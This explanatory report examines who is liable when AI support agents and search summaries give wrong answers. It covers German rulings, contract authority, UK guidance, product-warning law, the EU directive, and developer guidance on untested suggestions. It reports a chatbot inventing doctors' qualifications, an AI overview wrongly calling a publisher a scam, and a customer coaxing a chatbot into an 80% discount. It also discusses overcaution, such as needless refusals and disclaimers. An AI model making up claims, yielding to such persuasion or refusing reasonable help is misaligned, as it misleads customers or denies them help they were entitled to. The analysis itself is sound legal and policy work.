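The chatbot in the German case was much closer to today's support agents. Aesthetify sells cosmetic treatments, and its two managing directors are doctors who appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. On 3 April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on the company's website whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It said yes and offered an appointment. In answer to two more questions, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and in "aesthetic treatments". Neither man had completed specialist training, and the last two specialist titles do not exist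 in Germany.

The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued the company under the German law against unfair competition, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled on 12 May 2026 (case 4 UKl 3/25). The company's website had never described its directors as specialists. The company said a contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on the website's texts and FAQs, which both sides agreed contained nothing false on this point. If that account is right, the chatbot made up the claim that the directors were specialists even though the documentation was accurate. The website did advertise the specialist qualifications of other doctors at the practice, which may have caused the error.

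Aesthetify argued that the answers were not its own conduct, because the system worked autonomously from probabilities and no human had chosen any particular answer. The judges replied that a company can act through technical means. They relied on a 2021 decision by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, about a company's software that assembled contracts from a user's answers. Nobody at that company had approved the individual contracts either, but the company had chosen to offer the software.

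The judges' main reason was that Aesthetify controlled the chatbot. After receiving a warning letter, the company switched the chatbot off and then had it changed. A new instruction in the prompt told it to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for a specialist doctor, and a filter removed that word from its replies. The false answers then stopped. The judges took this as proof that the company had decisive influence over how the chatbot communicated, so the chatbot was a tool and not a third party. According to the law firm Härting's summary of the test, the output counts as the operator's own conduct as long as the operator can sufficiently influence the system.

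The court's use of a quick repair as evidence against the company seems a little unfair, but a court could probably find control without a repair, because the operator of a support agent writes its instructions. A more serious objection is that a filter for one word proves only that the company could stop an error it already knew about. But the judges also wrote that even if the company had owed only a duty to take reasonable precautions, it should have foreseen this question, because people considering cosmetic procedures obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist. The repair was easy, so the company could reasonably have made it before launch. That argument would be weaker for an obscure question that nobody anticipated, but the main ground of the judgment does not depend on foresight.

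Aesthetify also argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and check what they are told. The judges found no basis for this. They thought many consumers trust an answer more when it comes from a computer, because those consumers believe machines make fewer mistakes than people. The judges cited no study to support this assumption. More convincingly, they added that the company would hardly have chosen a chatbot to communicate with customers if customers distrusted its answers.

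The judges did not decide whether a company is also legally responsible for false statements that a user provokes with leading questions. They considered the questions in this case neutral.

The court ordered the company to stop, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and to pay €260 for the cost of the warning letter. No patient had to show that they had believed the chatbot or lost money. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the doctors as liable, but the defendant was the company. However, a court could detain the company's directors if it breached the order.

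The judgment was not final when issued, because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) records only that an appeal was open as of June, but DLA Piper wrote that month that the case "remains on appeal". The Federal Court of Justice appears not to have ruled by early December 2026. In November, the article *KI-Chatbots* (2026) was still citing the Hamm judgment to warn insurance brokers that they are responsible for what their chatbots tell customers.

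### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

A second German decision, sixteen days later, concerned a search engine rather than a support agent, but it deals more fully with the argument that users should check what the AI tells them. Google's AI Overviews are summaries that a language model writes and Google displays above its search results. In January 2026, a user searched for a publishing house together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious practices, such as luring customers into subscriptions. The model had apparently mixed the publisher up with unrelated companies. None of the linked pages connected the publisher to those companies, and the page listed as the first source did not mention the publisher.

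The regional court LG München I (2026) granted the publisher and a subsidiary an interim injunction on 28 May 2026 (case 26 O 869/26). Google had argued that a search engine only displays other people's content and is liable only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. The judges held that the overview was Google's own statement because it evaluated the results in its own words and under its own headings, gave the reader advice, and contained claims that appeared in none of the sources. Google could also have compared the text with the linked pages without contacting anyone. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability very unusual.

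Google also argued that sensible users see the links, can check them, and know not to trust AI text blindly. The judges held that this made no difference even if true, because someone who makes a false statement normally remains liable when the reader could have disproved it by researching further. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, since many people read only the front page. The overview was complete in itself and gave no sign that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to look further. The judges added that the feature would lose much of its usefulness if users had to check every link.

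The overview was labeled as AI-generated, but the judges evidently did not think the label alone warned readers that the content might be wrong. A small "AI assistant" badge may therefore not protect an operator either.

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court ruled in Google's favor. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) compares the two decisions. In Berlin, a perfume brand objected to AI overviews that pointed users to cheaper imitations. The court found that Google had not used the brand's trademarks for its own business, partly because the text stayed close to the search results and linked each statement to one of them. The decision concerned trademark law, so it does not contradict the Munich ruling. SKW Schwarz concludes that a provider is more likely to be treated as the author the further its AI's text moves from the sources. Grounding could therefore help a search engine argue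 that it is only displaying other people's content. A support agent's operator cannot make that argument, because the documentation is its own, but grounding should still reduce false statements.

*Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in mid-June that Google was set to appeal. No decision on an appeal seems to have come out by early December.

### When a chatbot's promise could bind the company in contract

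None of these rulings made a company keep a promise, but contract law can. It can also make the company pay what the promise was worth, even if the customer lost nothing by believing it. Whether a promise made on a company's behalf binds the company depends on the authority of the person who made it, which can be actual or apparent. Actual authority is what the company has allowed that person to do. Apparent authority is what the company's own behaviour leads a reasonable customer to believe the person may do. If a shop secretly forbids its manager to give discounts above 10%, a customer who doesn't know about the limit may still be able to hold the shop to a 15% discount the manager agreed to.

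Hinojosa argues that courts should apply the same doctrine to chatbots. The company puts its brand on the chat window and presents it as the official channel for customer service, and the customer cannot see which promises the company has authorised. On this view, a prompt instruction not to make promises limits only the model's actual authority. The instruction might prevent a promise, but it doesn't protect the company once the model has made one to a customer who never saw the prompt.

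Agency is ordinarily a relationship between persons, which makes it difficult to apply to a chatbot. Hinojosa thinks courts can apply existing doctrine without treating AI as a legal person. A court could also avoid the problem by following the approach in Hamm, treating the chatbot's message as the company's own and asking what a reasonable customer would have understood by it. Either way, the parties will mostly argue about whether the customer's belief was reasonable.

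Hinojosa's main example is a weak case for the customer. According to a Reddit post from February 2026, a customer of a small British business spent an hour talking its chatbot into a discount, which rose in stages to 80%. The chatbot generated a coupon code, but the ordering system rejected it, so the customer paid a deposit on an order worth more than £8,000 and wrote the code in the comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit, and no court has ruled on the dispute. The hour of persuasion and the rejected code both gave the customer reason to doubt the discount. Courts in common-law countries generally do not hold a seller to an offer that the buyer knew, or plainly ought to have known, was a mistake. If a chatbot offers 10% off a first order unprompted, the customer has no such reason for doubt, and the company would have a much weaker case for refusing.

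Whether an agent's promise binds the company can also depend on when the agent makes it. In common-law countries, a promise normally binds as a contract only if the other side gives something in return. If the agent tells a shopper that a dryer comes with free repairs for three years and the shopper buys it, the promise may become part of the sale contract. If the agent promises a free repair to someone who bought the dryer a year ago, that customer has given nothing new in return. They may still have a claim if they acted on the promise, for example by turning down a cheap repair elsewhere. They may also have a right to the repair under the warranty or consumer law, whatever the agent said.

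By this reasoning, Moffatt might also have had a claim in contract, since they bought two tickets in response to being told they had a right to a refund. The tribunal did not consider this.

### Regulators and the position in the United States

Most disputes over a chatbot's mistake are too small to be worth a lawsuit. Bilanz's *Hilfe, falsche Info vom Chatbot! Wer jetzt haftet* (2026) describes a Swiss customer who was billed wrongly because of the mobile provider GoMo's chatbot and recovered 44 francs after weeks of argument. Even if no customer sues, a regulator can act on a pattern of such errors across thousands of customers.

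In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, published on 9 March 2026, states that businesses are as responsible for an AI agent's conduct as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and might have to compensate the customers affected. An operator that bought its agent from a vendor may be able to recover some of this money under their contract, but it remains responsible to the regulator.

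In its guidance, the CMA also expects a support agent to answer accurately about prices, products and customers' rights, and not to mislead people by leaving things out. The business should test the agent before launch, have someone with suitable experience review its conversations regularly, and correct problems quickly. It should also tell customers that they are dealing with AI if that might affect their decisions. The guidance is not legislation, so a court could take a different view, but the CMA would bring many of the cases.

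DLA Piper knew of no comparable US ruling as of 15 June 2026. The closest cases then pending concerned claims that chatbots had practised medicine or law without a licence. Others were brought against AI developers over defamation or harm to users' mental health. A California law enacted in 2025, AB 316, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

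DLA Piper suggests that courts may be moving towards strict liability for chatbots' statements, meaning liability without proof of carelessness. This fits the Hamm judgment, which did not require carelessness, better than it fits Moffatt, where the tribunal required proof of carelessness but was easily satisfied.

### Does a flag change the result?

None of the three main rulings involved a reply that told the user a particular statement was uncertain, so the effect of a flag is a matter of applying their reasoning to new facts. Take three replies to the dryer owner from the earlier example:

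- **Documented claim:** "The manual says to clean the lint filter when this code appears."
- **Flagged suggestion:** "The manual doesn't cover this. Another wall socket might help, but we haven't tested that."
- **Flagged commitment:** "The repair should be free, but I can't confirm that."

The table applies the five elements of negligent misrepresentation to each.

| Element | Documented claim | Flagged suggestion | Flagged commitment |
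|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Untrue or misleading | If the manual has no such step, or has it for another code | Hard to prove, unless the reply leaves out a known risk | Probably, if the company's rules exclude the repair |
| Negligence | Depends on how the operator checks replies against the manual | The flag is evidence of care about accuracy, but not about safety | Hard to excuse if the agent could have found the rule |
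| Reasonable reliance | Yes | As something to try, but not as a diagnosis | Weak, if the customer could easily have waited for confirmation |
| Loss | Such as a technician's fee for a fault that the wrong step left in place | Often none | Such as the bill for a repair the customer would not have ordered |

Flagging a suggestion as untested helps because it changes what the company is claiming. If the agent says that trying another socket "might help, but we haven't tested that", the statement remains true even if the other socket makes no difference. The customer could still reasonably assume that the company knows of no reason not to try it. If the manual forbids extension leads and the agent doesn't mention this, the omission misleads a customer whose cable is too short to reach the other socket, and the flag doesn't correct that. If someone gets hurt, separate rules on product safety and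 the duty to warn also apply.

The exact wording matters more when the agent makes a commitment. Even if Air Canada's chat window had carried a notice that AI can make mistakes, the tribunal would probably have reached the same result on the chatbot's definite answer to Moffatt about the 90 days. A customer cannot tell from a general notice which statement to doubt, and both German courts rejected the related argument that users already know AI can make mistakes. Hinojosa likewise argues that boilerplate disclaimers should not defeat a customer's reliance on an official channel.

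If the chatbot had instead replied that it could find no rule on claims after travel and that Moffatt should ask the reservations desk before booking, the claim would probably have failed. The finding of reasonable reliance rested on Moffatt having no reason to doubt the chatbot, and this reply would have given them one. Asking would also have been easy, since Moffatt phoned the airline that same day about the size of the discount. Such a reply, though, would have promised nothing, because it abstains and refers the customer to a person.

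Wording in between is harder to judge, such as "you can probably claim within 90 days, but I can't confirm it". A customer with a week to spare should probably check before spending $1,600. Relying on "probably" looks much more reasonable for someone who must fly to a funeral the next morning and can't reach anyone by phone. The airline would still have been careless, since the right answer was on the page the chatbot linked to. A court might also split the loss between the airline and the customer. Nobody can be confident of the outcome until a court has ruled on such a case.

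A flag is probably most useful against a claim based on apparent authority. If the reply states that only the refunds team can approve a payment, the customer would struggle to argue that they thought the agent could. The agent must also act consistently with that statement, because if it then sends a coupon code or says the refund is on its way, the customer has good reason to think that someone has approved it.

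Flagging uncertainty helps much less when the operator already knows the answer. If Aesthetify's chatbot had replied that the directors were "probably specialists, though I can't confirm that", a patient could still have booked because of it, and the company knew they were not specialists. The UK guidance requires accurate answers about prices, products and rights, so "I'm not sure" does not meet that requirement when the company's own terms settle the question.

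The same applies when the agent wrongly tells a customer that they are owed nothing, as many models did in the tests with invented refund policies. An answer like "I don't think you can return a faulty dryer after 30 days, but please check" may make someone give up a valid claim. Flagging the uncertainty makes the answer more honest, but a customer who doesn't check still loses the refund.

Finally, a false statement can harm people who never relied on it. The publisher in Munich was harmed because other people might believe the overview. If a support agent tells a dryer owner that a local repair shop is known for fraud, adding "but I haven't verified this" gives the owner a reason for caution and may affect how a court reads the statement, but it does little for the shop if the owner goes elsewhere.

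## What do product-safety rules require of warnings and instructions?

A company that sells a physical product must warn users about foreseeable hazards, including those from predictable misuse, and explain how to avoid them. But a warning does not excuse a hazard that the company could reasonably have eliminated by changing the design. Lawmakers and courts developed these rules for manuals and labels, and nobody has settled how far they apply to a support agent's replies. But the rules give an operator a good idea of which improvised advice needs a warning and which advice the agent should never give.

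### Why a warning comes last

Instructions describe how to use and care for a product, while warnings describe its dangers. "Clean the lint filter after every load" is an instruction, and "built-up lint can catch fire" is a warning. Owners need both, because they may skip the cleaning if they don't know about the fire risk, and they may not know how to reduce that risk if they have only the warning.

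Safety engineers first try to remove a hazard from the design, then guard against whatever remains, and only then warn users about it. The designer of a dryer might choose a heater that runs cooler, then fit a thermal cut-out, then print a warning about lint. The warning comes last because, unlike a cooler heater, it protects only people who read it, remember it and act on it.

The law reflects this order. The recitals (introductory explanations) of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) on defective products say that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and that a company cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* explains that in the United States, a design can be defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable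 risk. A manufacturer that could easily have fitted a cut-out may therefore lose in court even if it gave a clear warning.

An agent that tells an owner to bypass the dryer's cut-out replaces a guard with a safeguard lower in this order, the owner's caution. The engineers added the cut-out because they didn't want to rely on that caution.

### The duty to warn in the United States

US product liability is mostly state law made by judges. The best-known summary is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, which binds nobody until a court adopts it. It recognises three kinds of defect, in manufacturing, in design, and in instructions or warnings. Under section 2(c), a product has the last kind of defect if three conditions hold:

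1. The product posed a foreseeable risk of harm.
2. Reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced or avoided that risk.
3. Their absence made the product "not reasonably safe".

A company does not have to warn about everything. Open Casebook's *Products Liability* notes that a warning costs so little to add that leaving one out can easily look careless afterwards, but that too many warnings can confuse users or dull their attention. An operator runs the same risk if its agent adds a caution to every reply.

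A risk can be foreseeable even when the user does something the manufacturer never intended. Owners predictably use an extension lead when the cable is too short, which is presumably why Miele's manual forbids it. Misuse and modification can still be a defence, for example when an owner rewires a machine despite a clear prohibition. But if the company's own support agent suggested the rewiring, the company could hardly argue that it was unforeseeable.

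Section 2 judges a product as it was when the company sold it, but the support agent usually becomes involved later. Section 10 of the Restatement covers warnings after the sale, although not every state recognises such a duty. A seller may have to warn if it knows or should know of a substantial risk, can identify the people in danger, can assume they are unaware of it, and can reach them effectively. The risk must also be serious enough to justify the burden of warning them. Finding the owner of a dryer sold years ago is often the hard part, but an owner who reports a burning smell in the support chat is already in contact with the company, which could give the warning in one sentence.

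The manufacturer and the agent's operator may also be different companies. The American Law Institute reports that Utah's Supreme Court uses a reasonableness test to decide whether a manufacturer must warn users directly or can leave this to an intermediary. A dryer manufacturer might argue that it gave its warnings to a retailer whose AI support agent should have passed them on. A court would probably consider how reliably the agent passed warnings on.

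### When reassurance cancels a warning

A company can print an adequate warning and then undermine it with its marketing. In the 1950s and 1960s, the drug company Parke, Davis sold Chloromycetin, an antibiotic that caused bone marrow failure in some patients. The US Food and Drug Administration required a warning on the label from 1952. The company's salesmen still urged doctors to use the drug and gave no spoken warnings, although the brochures they left apparently contained written ones. The company also handed out calendars and rulers that carried the drug's name but no warning. Phyllis Stevens received the drug after lung surgery in 1964. Her bone marrow failed, and she died of pneumonia in December 1965.

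Sullivan (1973) wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court of California in *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co* that overpromoting a product may erode or "even nullify" an adequate warning. The court reinstated a $400,000 verdict against the company and the doctor. It also held that a warning in the regulator's wording may be inadequate if the company has reason to know of greater dangers.

The doctor testified that he had known about the risk, so the company argued that its promotion had not caused the death. The court answered that the jury could disbelieve the doctor and infer that the promotion had influenced him, perhaps without his noticing. It added that even if he did know the risk, the company could have foreseen that its campaign would lead doctors to prescribe the drug anyway.

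No court seems to have applied this doctrine to a chatbot. Suppose a dryer owner tells the agent that the manual forbids extension leads but theirs is heavy-duty, and the agent replies that heavy-duty leads are generally fine. In some ways the owner's case would be stronger than the Stevens family's. The reply addresses the exact warning and comes just before the owner acts. The owner would also have a transcript, whereas the family had to rely on circumstantial evidence that the promotion had influenced the doctor.

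The salesmen's role also resembles that of an AI agent. Sullivan quotes *Incollingo v. Ewing*, an earlier Pennsylvania decision about the same drug. The judges there reasoned that if salesmen were an effective way to explain a product, a jury could find that they were also an effective way to convey a warning. A company that uses an agent to explain its dryers would have trouble arguing that the agent was the wrong way to deliver a warning.

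The operator could fairly reply that one stray sentence from a language model is very different from what Parke, Davis did. The company ran a deliberate campaign for more than a decade, and its management wrote letters that played down the danger. The difference matters because the verdict rested on negligence, after the trial judge had dismissed the claims that did not require carelessness. An operator that had tested its agent and told it to repeat the manual's warnings could argue that it took reasonable care. That defence would be much weaker if its logs contained months of replies approving extension leads.

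The operator could also argue that the owner read the warning and took the risk, while Stevens relied on her doctor. Many US courts would reduce the damages for the owner's share of the fault. But the owner asked because they took the warning seriously, and the company told them not to worry.

The doctrine would therefore probably apply to a reply that contradicts a specific safety warning, at least if the operator had reason to know that its agent gave such replies. It is much less likely to apply to generally cheerful remarks, such as calling a repair "an easy fix". An agent that gives a risky step but omits the manual's warning falls between these two cases. The salesmen's silence counted against Parke, Davis, but as part of a larger campaign.

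### What a warning has to contain

Many US manufacturers follow the Z535 standards of ANSI, the American National Standards Institute. A safety label under Z535.4 identifies the hazard, shows how serious it is with a signal word in capitals, and states the probable consequences of exposure and how to avoid the hazard. The table gives the threshold for each signal word, with invented examples for a dryer.

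| Signal word | When to use it | Dryer example |
|---|---|---|
| DANGER | The hazard will cause death or serious injury if not avoided | Touching live parts inside the open casing |
| WARNING | The hazard could cause death or serious injury if not avoided | An extension lead that overheats and starts a fire |
| CAUTION | The hazard could cause minor or moderate injury if not avoided | A drum that is still hot after the cycle |
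| NOTICE | The message concerns something other than physical injury | A cleaner that damages the moisture sensor |

DANGER and WARNING differ in how certain the harm is, while WARNING and CAUTION differ in how severe it is. According to In Compliance Magazine's *Designing Effective Product Safety Labels*, the international standard ISO 3864-2 also defines these three words this way, and companies should keep DANGER for the most extreme situations. If an agent uses DANGER for a warm drum, it has no stronger word to use for a live wire.

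By this standard, "we haven't tested this" is not a safety warning. The customer learns how much the company knows, but not what the hazard is, what it could cause or how to avoid harm. A full warning about the extension lead could read: "WARNING: An extension lead can overheat and start a fire. Plug the dryer directly into a wall socket." If a suggestion is both undocumented and risky, the reply needs both the "we haven't tested this" flag and a full warning.

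Support agents can also miss warnings because of where manuals place them. According to ANSI, its standard for manuals, Z535.6, covers safety messages that are grouped in a safety chapter, apply to a whole section, or belong to a particular step. If a manual gives the instruction to unplug the machine only once for a whole chapter, a retrieval system that searches in short chunks can easily find the step for cleaning a sensor and miss that instruction. The agent would then quote the manual accurately but omit the warning. An operator could avoid this by attaching the relevant warnings to every chunk.

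Z535.6 does not cover media that a reader can't print, such as animations. In September 2024, ANSI published a separate standard for electronic media, Z535.7, and it lists websites, apps, video, displays on products and augmented reality as examples. Chatbots are not on the list, though a chat window is normally part of a website or app. The standard would not help much with deciding when an agent should warn. It covers only the design of visual messages that use the Z535 elements, according to *Product Safety Information in Electronic Media*, the official description from NEMA, the trade association that develops the standard.

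### Instructions need checking before release

IEC/IEEE 82079-1 is the main international standard for manuals. According to ISO's *Preparation of information for use (instructions for use) of products* (2019), it covers instructions for everything from a tin of paint to large industrial plants. The current edition also sets requirements for how a company produces instructions, including the preparation process, the professional skills the work requires, and empirical methods for evaluating the result (IEC, 2019).

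tcworld's *Information for use of products* explains that the evaluation should include a trial with people who have never used the product or its instructions. Such trials catch mistakes that an expert reader would miss. For example, an engineer knows that "wipe the sensor" means the two metal strips inside the drum, but a new owner may unscrew a panel to look for the sensor.

A step that an agent improvises goes through none of these checks. The agent writes it in seconds, and no competent person reviews it or tests it with inexperienced users before it reaches the customer. Human support staff improvise too, but a technician on the phone may have seen the machine and can hear the caller hesitate. One agent can also give the same untested step to thousands of owners before anyone notices.

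The standard doesn't require a company to test every sentence it sends a customer, and it is unclear whether a chat reply counts as "instructions for use". An operator can still follow the standard's logic by collecting its agent's frequent suggestions, having an engineer and a few inexperienced users try them, and adding the good ones to the documentation.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

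The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and expressly covers software. The original text applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and kept the old rules only for those placed on the market before that date, so neither would have covered products placed on the market on 9 December itself. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), published on 7 May, closed the gap by changing "after 9 December" to "after 8 December".

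Each member state also has to pass its own law, and some are late. Germany published its law on 27 October 2026, but Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. They do not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider, among other things, the product's instructions, its foreseeable use and any ability to learn after sale. Foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a lapse of concentration or the behaviour of children.

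Several rules make it harder for a company to defend an AI system:

- If the claim is plausible, the company has to disclose relevant evidence, which could include chat logs and the agent's instructions. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. They don't have to explain how the AI system works.
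- A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes, according to the recitals.
- The company cannot exclude its liability by contract, so "follow this advice at your own risk" in the terms of use would not help.

The company can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That would be difficult to prove for invented advice, since researchers have published many tests in which language models produced it.

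The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property, and loss of data that the owner does not use for work. It does not cover purely financial loss, so Moffatt's claim against Air Canada and a dispute over a promised free repair would both fall outside it.

### Is a support agent a product?

Whether the directive covers a support agent's bad advice depends on whether a court treats the agent as a product in its own right, as part of the dryer, or as a separate service.

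The argument that an AI agent is a product starts from the rule that software counts as one however the company supplies it, including over the internet. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) concludes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people. Operators usually give customers free access to their agents rather than selling them, but the directive also covers products supplied free in the course of business. Its definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use or puts their name on one, so an operator that builds or brands its agent could qualify. Januschewsky argues that a business doesn't become a manufacturer by using AI only internally, as a tax adviser does when drafting letters with ChatGPT. A public chat window is different because customers use the software themselves.

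The main objection is that the recitals exclude information from product liability, including the content of digital files such as e-books. Under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held in the 2021 *Krone* case that harmful health advice in a newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. An operator would say that wrong advice in a chat is no different, since in both cases someone reads it and acts on it.

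The injured owner would reply that the newspaper column was fixed text written by a human, whereas the agent generates its advice by running. The owner would also cite the recitals, which describe software as able to cause damage "through its execution". The owner's argument seems somewhat stronger, because if all generated text counted as mere information, the rule on unexpected behaviour would hardly apply to chatbots. But the wording supports both readings, and no court has yet had the chance to decide between them.

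An agent could instead be part of the dryer. The directive treats a digital service as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the service is within the manufacturer's control. One example in the recitals is a voice assistant that controls products. A chat window on the manufacturer's website would fail this test, because the dryer runs without it. An agent in the dryer's app that starts cycles and resets error codes might pass if those functions depend on it. The manufacturer would then be liable for a defect in the agent as a defect in the dryer, even if another company supplied the agent.

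If the manual sends owners to the chat for troubleshooting, an owner could also argue that the agent's replies are part of the dryer's instructions for use and maintenance. A court judges a product as of the moment it left the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply software updates. A bad reply in 2028 could therefore count against a connected dryer sold in 2027, but probably not against a basic one that the manufacturer can't update.

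If none of these arguments succeeds, the agent is a **separate service**. The directive does not cover services as such, so the owner would have to rely on national law, usually by proving carelessness. The EU proposed an AI Liability Directive but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left and the renewed calls for legislation. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that lawmakers were still split in late October.

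### Which dryer advice could a warning make acceptable?

The suggestion to try the other socket needs a warning, because some owners will use an extension lead to reach it. The warning given above makes the suggestion reasonable, since an owner whose cable doesn't reach will know to stop.

If an agent takes the instruction to wipe the moisture sensor from the sister model's manual, it has to include the warnings that come with that step, such as to unplug the machine and let the drum cool. It also can't assume those warnings are complete, because the sensor on this dryer may sit closer to something hot or electrically live.

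No warning could make the bypass acceptable. A proper warning explains how to avoid the harm, so this one would have to say that bypassing the cut-out can cause a fire and that the owner should not do it, which contradicts the advice. With the socket advice, the owner can follow both the advice and the warning by trying another socket without using an extension lead.

This test is useful but not sufficient, because the customer also has to be able to carry out the precaution and tell whether it has worked. Suppose the agent suggests taking off the back panel to clear lint from around the heater. A compatible warning exists (unplug the dryer first), but an ordinary owner has no way to check whether they have put the panel and its seals back correctly, and the dryer manual mentioned earlier reserves repairs that affect safety for a specialist. The same advice might be fine for a trained technician.

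If a dryer smells of burning, the agent should warn the owner to switch it off and unplug it before doing anything else, even if the agent has no repair to suggest.

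## When should an agent offer a suggestion nobody has tested?

An agent can reasonably offer an untested suggestion if it might well help and a failed attempt would do the customer little harm. It should not do so if a mistake could injure someone, and it should never make up a commitment. Some people would rule out even harmless suggestions. An operator can limit its agent to the documentation or let it use judgment on questions the documentation doesn't cover, and there are good arguments for both.

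### The case for staying within the documentation

If every answer comes from the same documentation, two customers with the same dryer and fault should get the same advice. In Cao's tests, when the airline policy was unclear, one model paid compensation in some attempts and refused it in others. An agent free to improvise repairs would probably vary at least as much.

Documented answers are also easier to check. A reviewer with no engineering training can compare a reply with the page it cites, but only someone who knows the machine can judge an improvised repair. Askell and Carlsmith make a similar point about rules in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. They say clear rules are predictable, make violations easier to identify, don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and are harder for a manipulative user to get around.

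Limiting an agent to approved text also reduces the company's legal risk, because courts have treated a chatbot's statements as the company's own.

If the operator tests the most common suggestions and adds the good ones to the manual, customers won't have to wait long for help. This does little for gaps in the manual that customers rarely run into, because few companies will pay an engineer to investigate a fault that three people have reported.

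### The case for judgment

Refusing to answer can also harm the customer. Someone whose dryer has stopped may pay a technician to discover a dead wall socket, or may find instructions online for bypassing the cut-out. Askell and Carlsmith reject the idea that an unhelpful answer is automatically safe. They want the model to consider its counterfactual impact, which is the difference its answer makes compared with what would have happened anyway. This can also count against answering, because a customer will probably trust the manufacturer's own agent more than a stranger on a forum, so a bad tip from the agent may do more damage.

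Manual writers can list the faults that testing revealed, but not every combination of old wiring, awkward sockets and second-hand parts that customers will report. An agent that rigidly follows rules written without such cases in mind can produce poor results.

A more practical objection is that agents restricted to the documentation don't reliably stay silent when it doesn't cover a problem. They may instead give a documented step that doesn't apply, as happened in DiagFlowBench, and this can be worse than an honest guess. A better prompt made this error much less common in DiagFlowBench, so the objection applies more to badly written restrictions than to restrictions in general.

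Anthropic's further reason concerns training. Askell and Carlsmith think that teaching a model even a narrow rule can change its behaviour broadly, though they present this as their current understanding. Their example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever someone discusses an emotional topic. A model that learned to follow this rule even when it didn't help the person might also put protecting itself from blame ahead of people's needs in other situations. This reasoning is about rules that a developer trains into a model, so one line in an operator's prompt may not have the same effect.

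The two approaches agree about most cases. Under both, the agent should recommend the documented filter cleaning and not the bypass. They disagree about tips like the wall socket, and that disagreement depends mainly on how well the agent judges risk and how long the customer would otherwise wait for a person.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

When an operator's instructions don't cover a request, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to help by default, within the spirit of those instructions. If a company uses Claude to support a software product and a customer asks a general coding question, Claude can typically answer, since the company would probably want it to. By the same reasoning, a dryer company's agent could suggest trying another wall socket if its instructions didn't limit it to the manual.

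The operator is free to impose such a limit. In one example, an airline tells its agent: "Do not discuss current weather conditions even if asked to." A new employee given this instruction would probably assume that the airline didn't want to appear to give authoritative advice about delays, and would tell customers, "I can't discuss the weather." Claude should do the same, even though the instruction seems, out of context, to withhold useful information. The restriction does passengers little harm, because they can easily find a forecast once they know the agent won't give one. A ban on untested repair advice has a similar motive, but it may do the customer more harm, since good advice about an unusual dryer fault is harder to find than a forecast.

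Some protections for the customer apply by default, whatever the operator's instructions. Claude should always be willing to say what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that the customer can look elsewhere. If someone's life is at risk, it should refer them to emergency services or give basic safety information. Presumably the airline's agent could warn a passenger about to drive through a flood to catch a flight. The same default would apply to the dryer that smells of burning, even if the manual doesn't cover it.

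Askell and Carlsmith also count excessive caution as a failure. They don't want Claude to refuse reasonable requests because of very unlikely harms, give vague answers out of needless caution, or add pointless warnings and disclaimers. One sentence telling the dryer owner that the manual doesn't cover the socket tip helps the owner decide how much to rely on the tip, but a paragraph about the general limitations of AI would only get in the way.

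They also hold the model to a higher standard for what it volunteers than for what someone asks it to do. For example, an agent needs a stronger justification for proposing that an owner bypass a thermal cut-out than for explaining how the cut-out works to an owner who asks.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), says that if a user's intent is unclear, the model should provide "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. When it can also take actions, it should be more cautious and try to minimise irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. In one example, a user wants old promotional emails deleted, and the model offers to archive them instead so that the user can recover them. A support agent that isn't sure whether a customer wants to cancel an order could likewise offer to put it on hold.

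An agent should express uncertainty whenever that would, or should, affect what the user does, and more explicitly when a wrong answer could cost a lot of money or cause injury. OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst, as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A hedged suggestion is therefore better than no answer if it's right, and worse if it's wrong. The agent doesn't know in advance which it will be, so whether to offer the suggestion also depends on how likely it is to be right and how much good or harm it would do.

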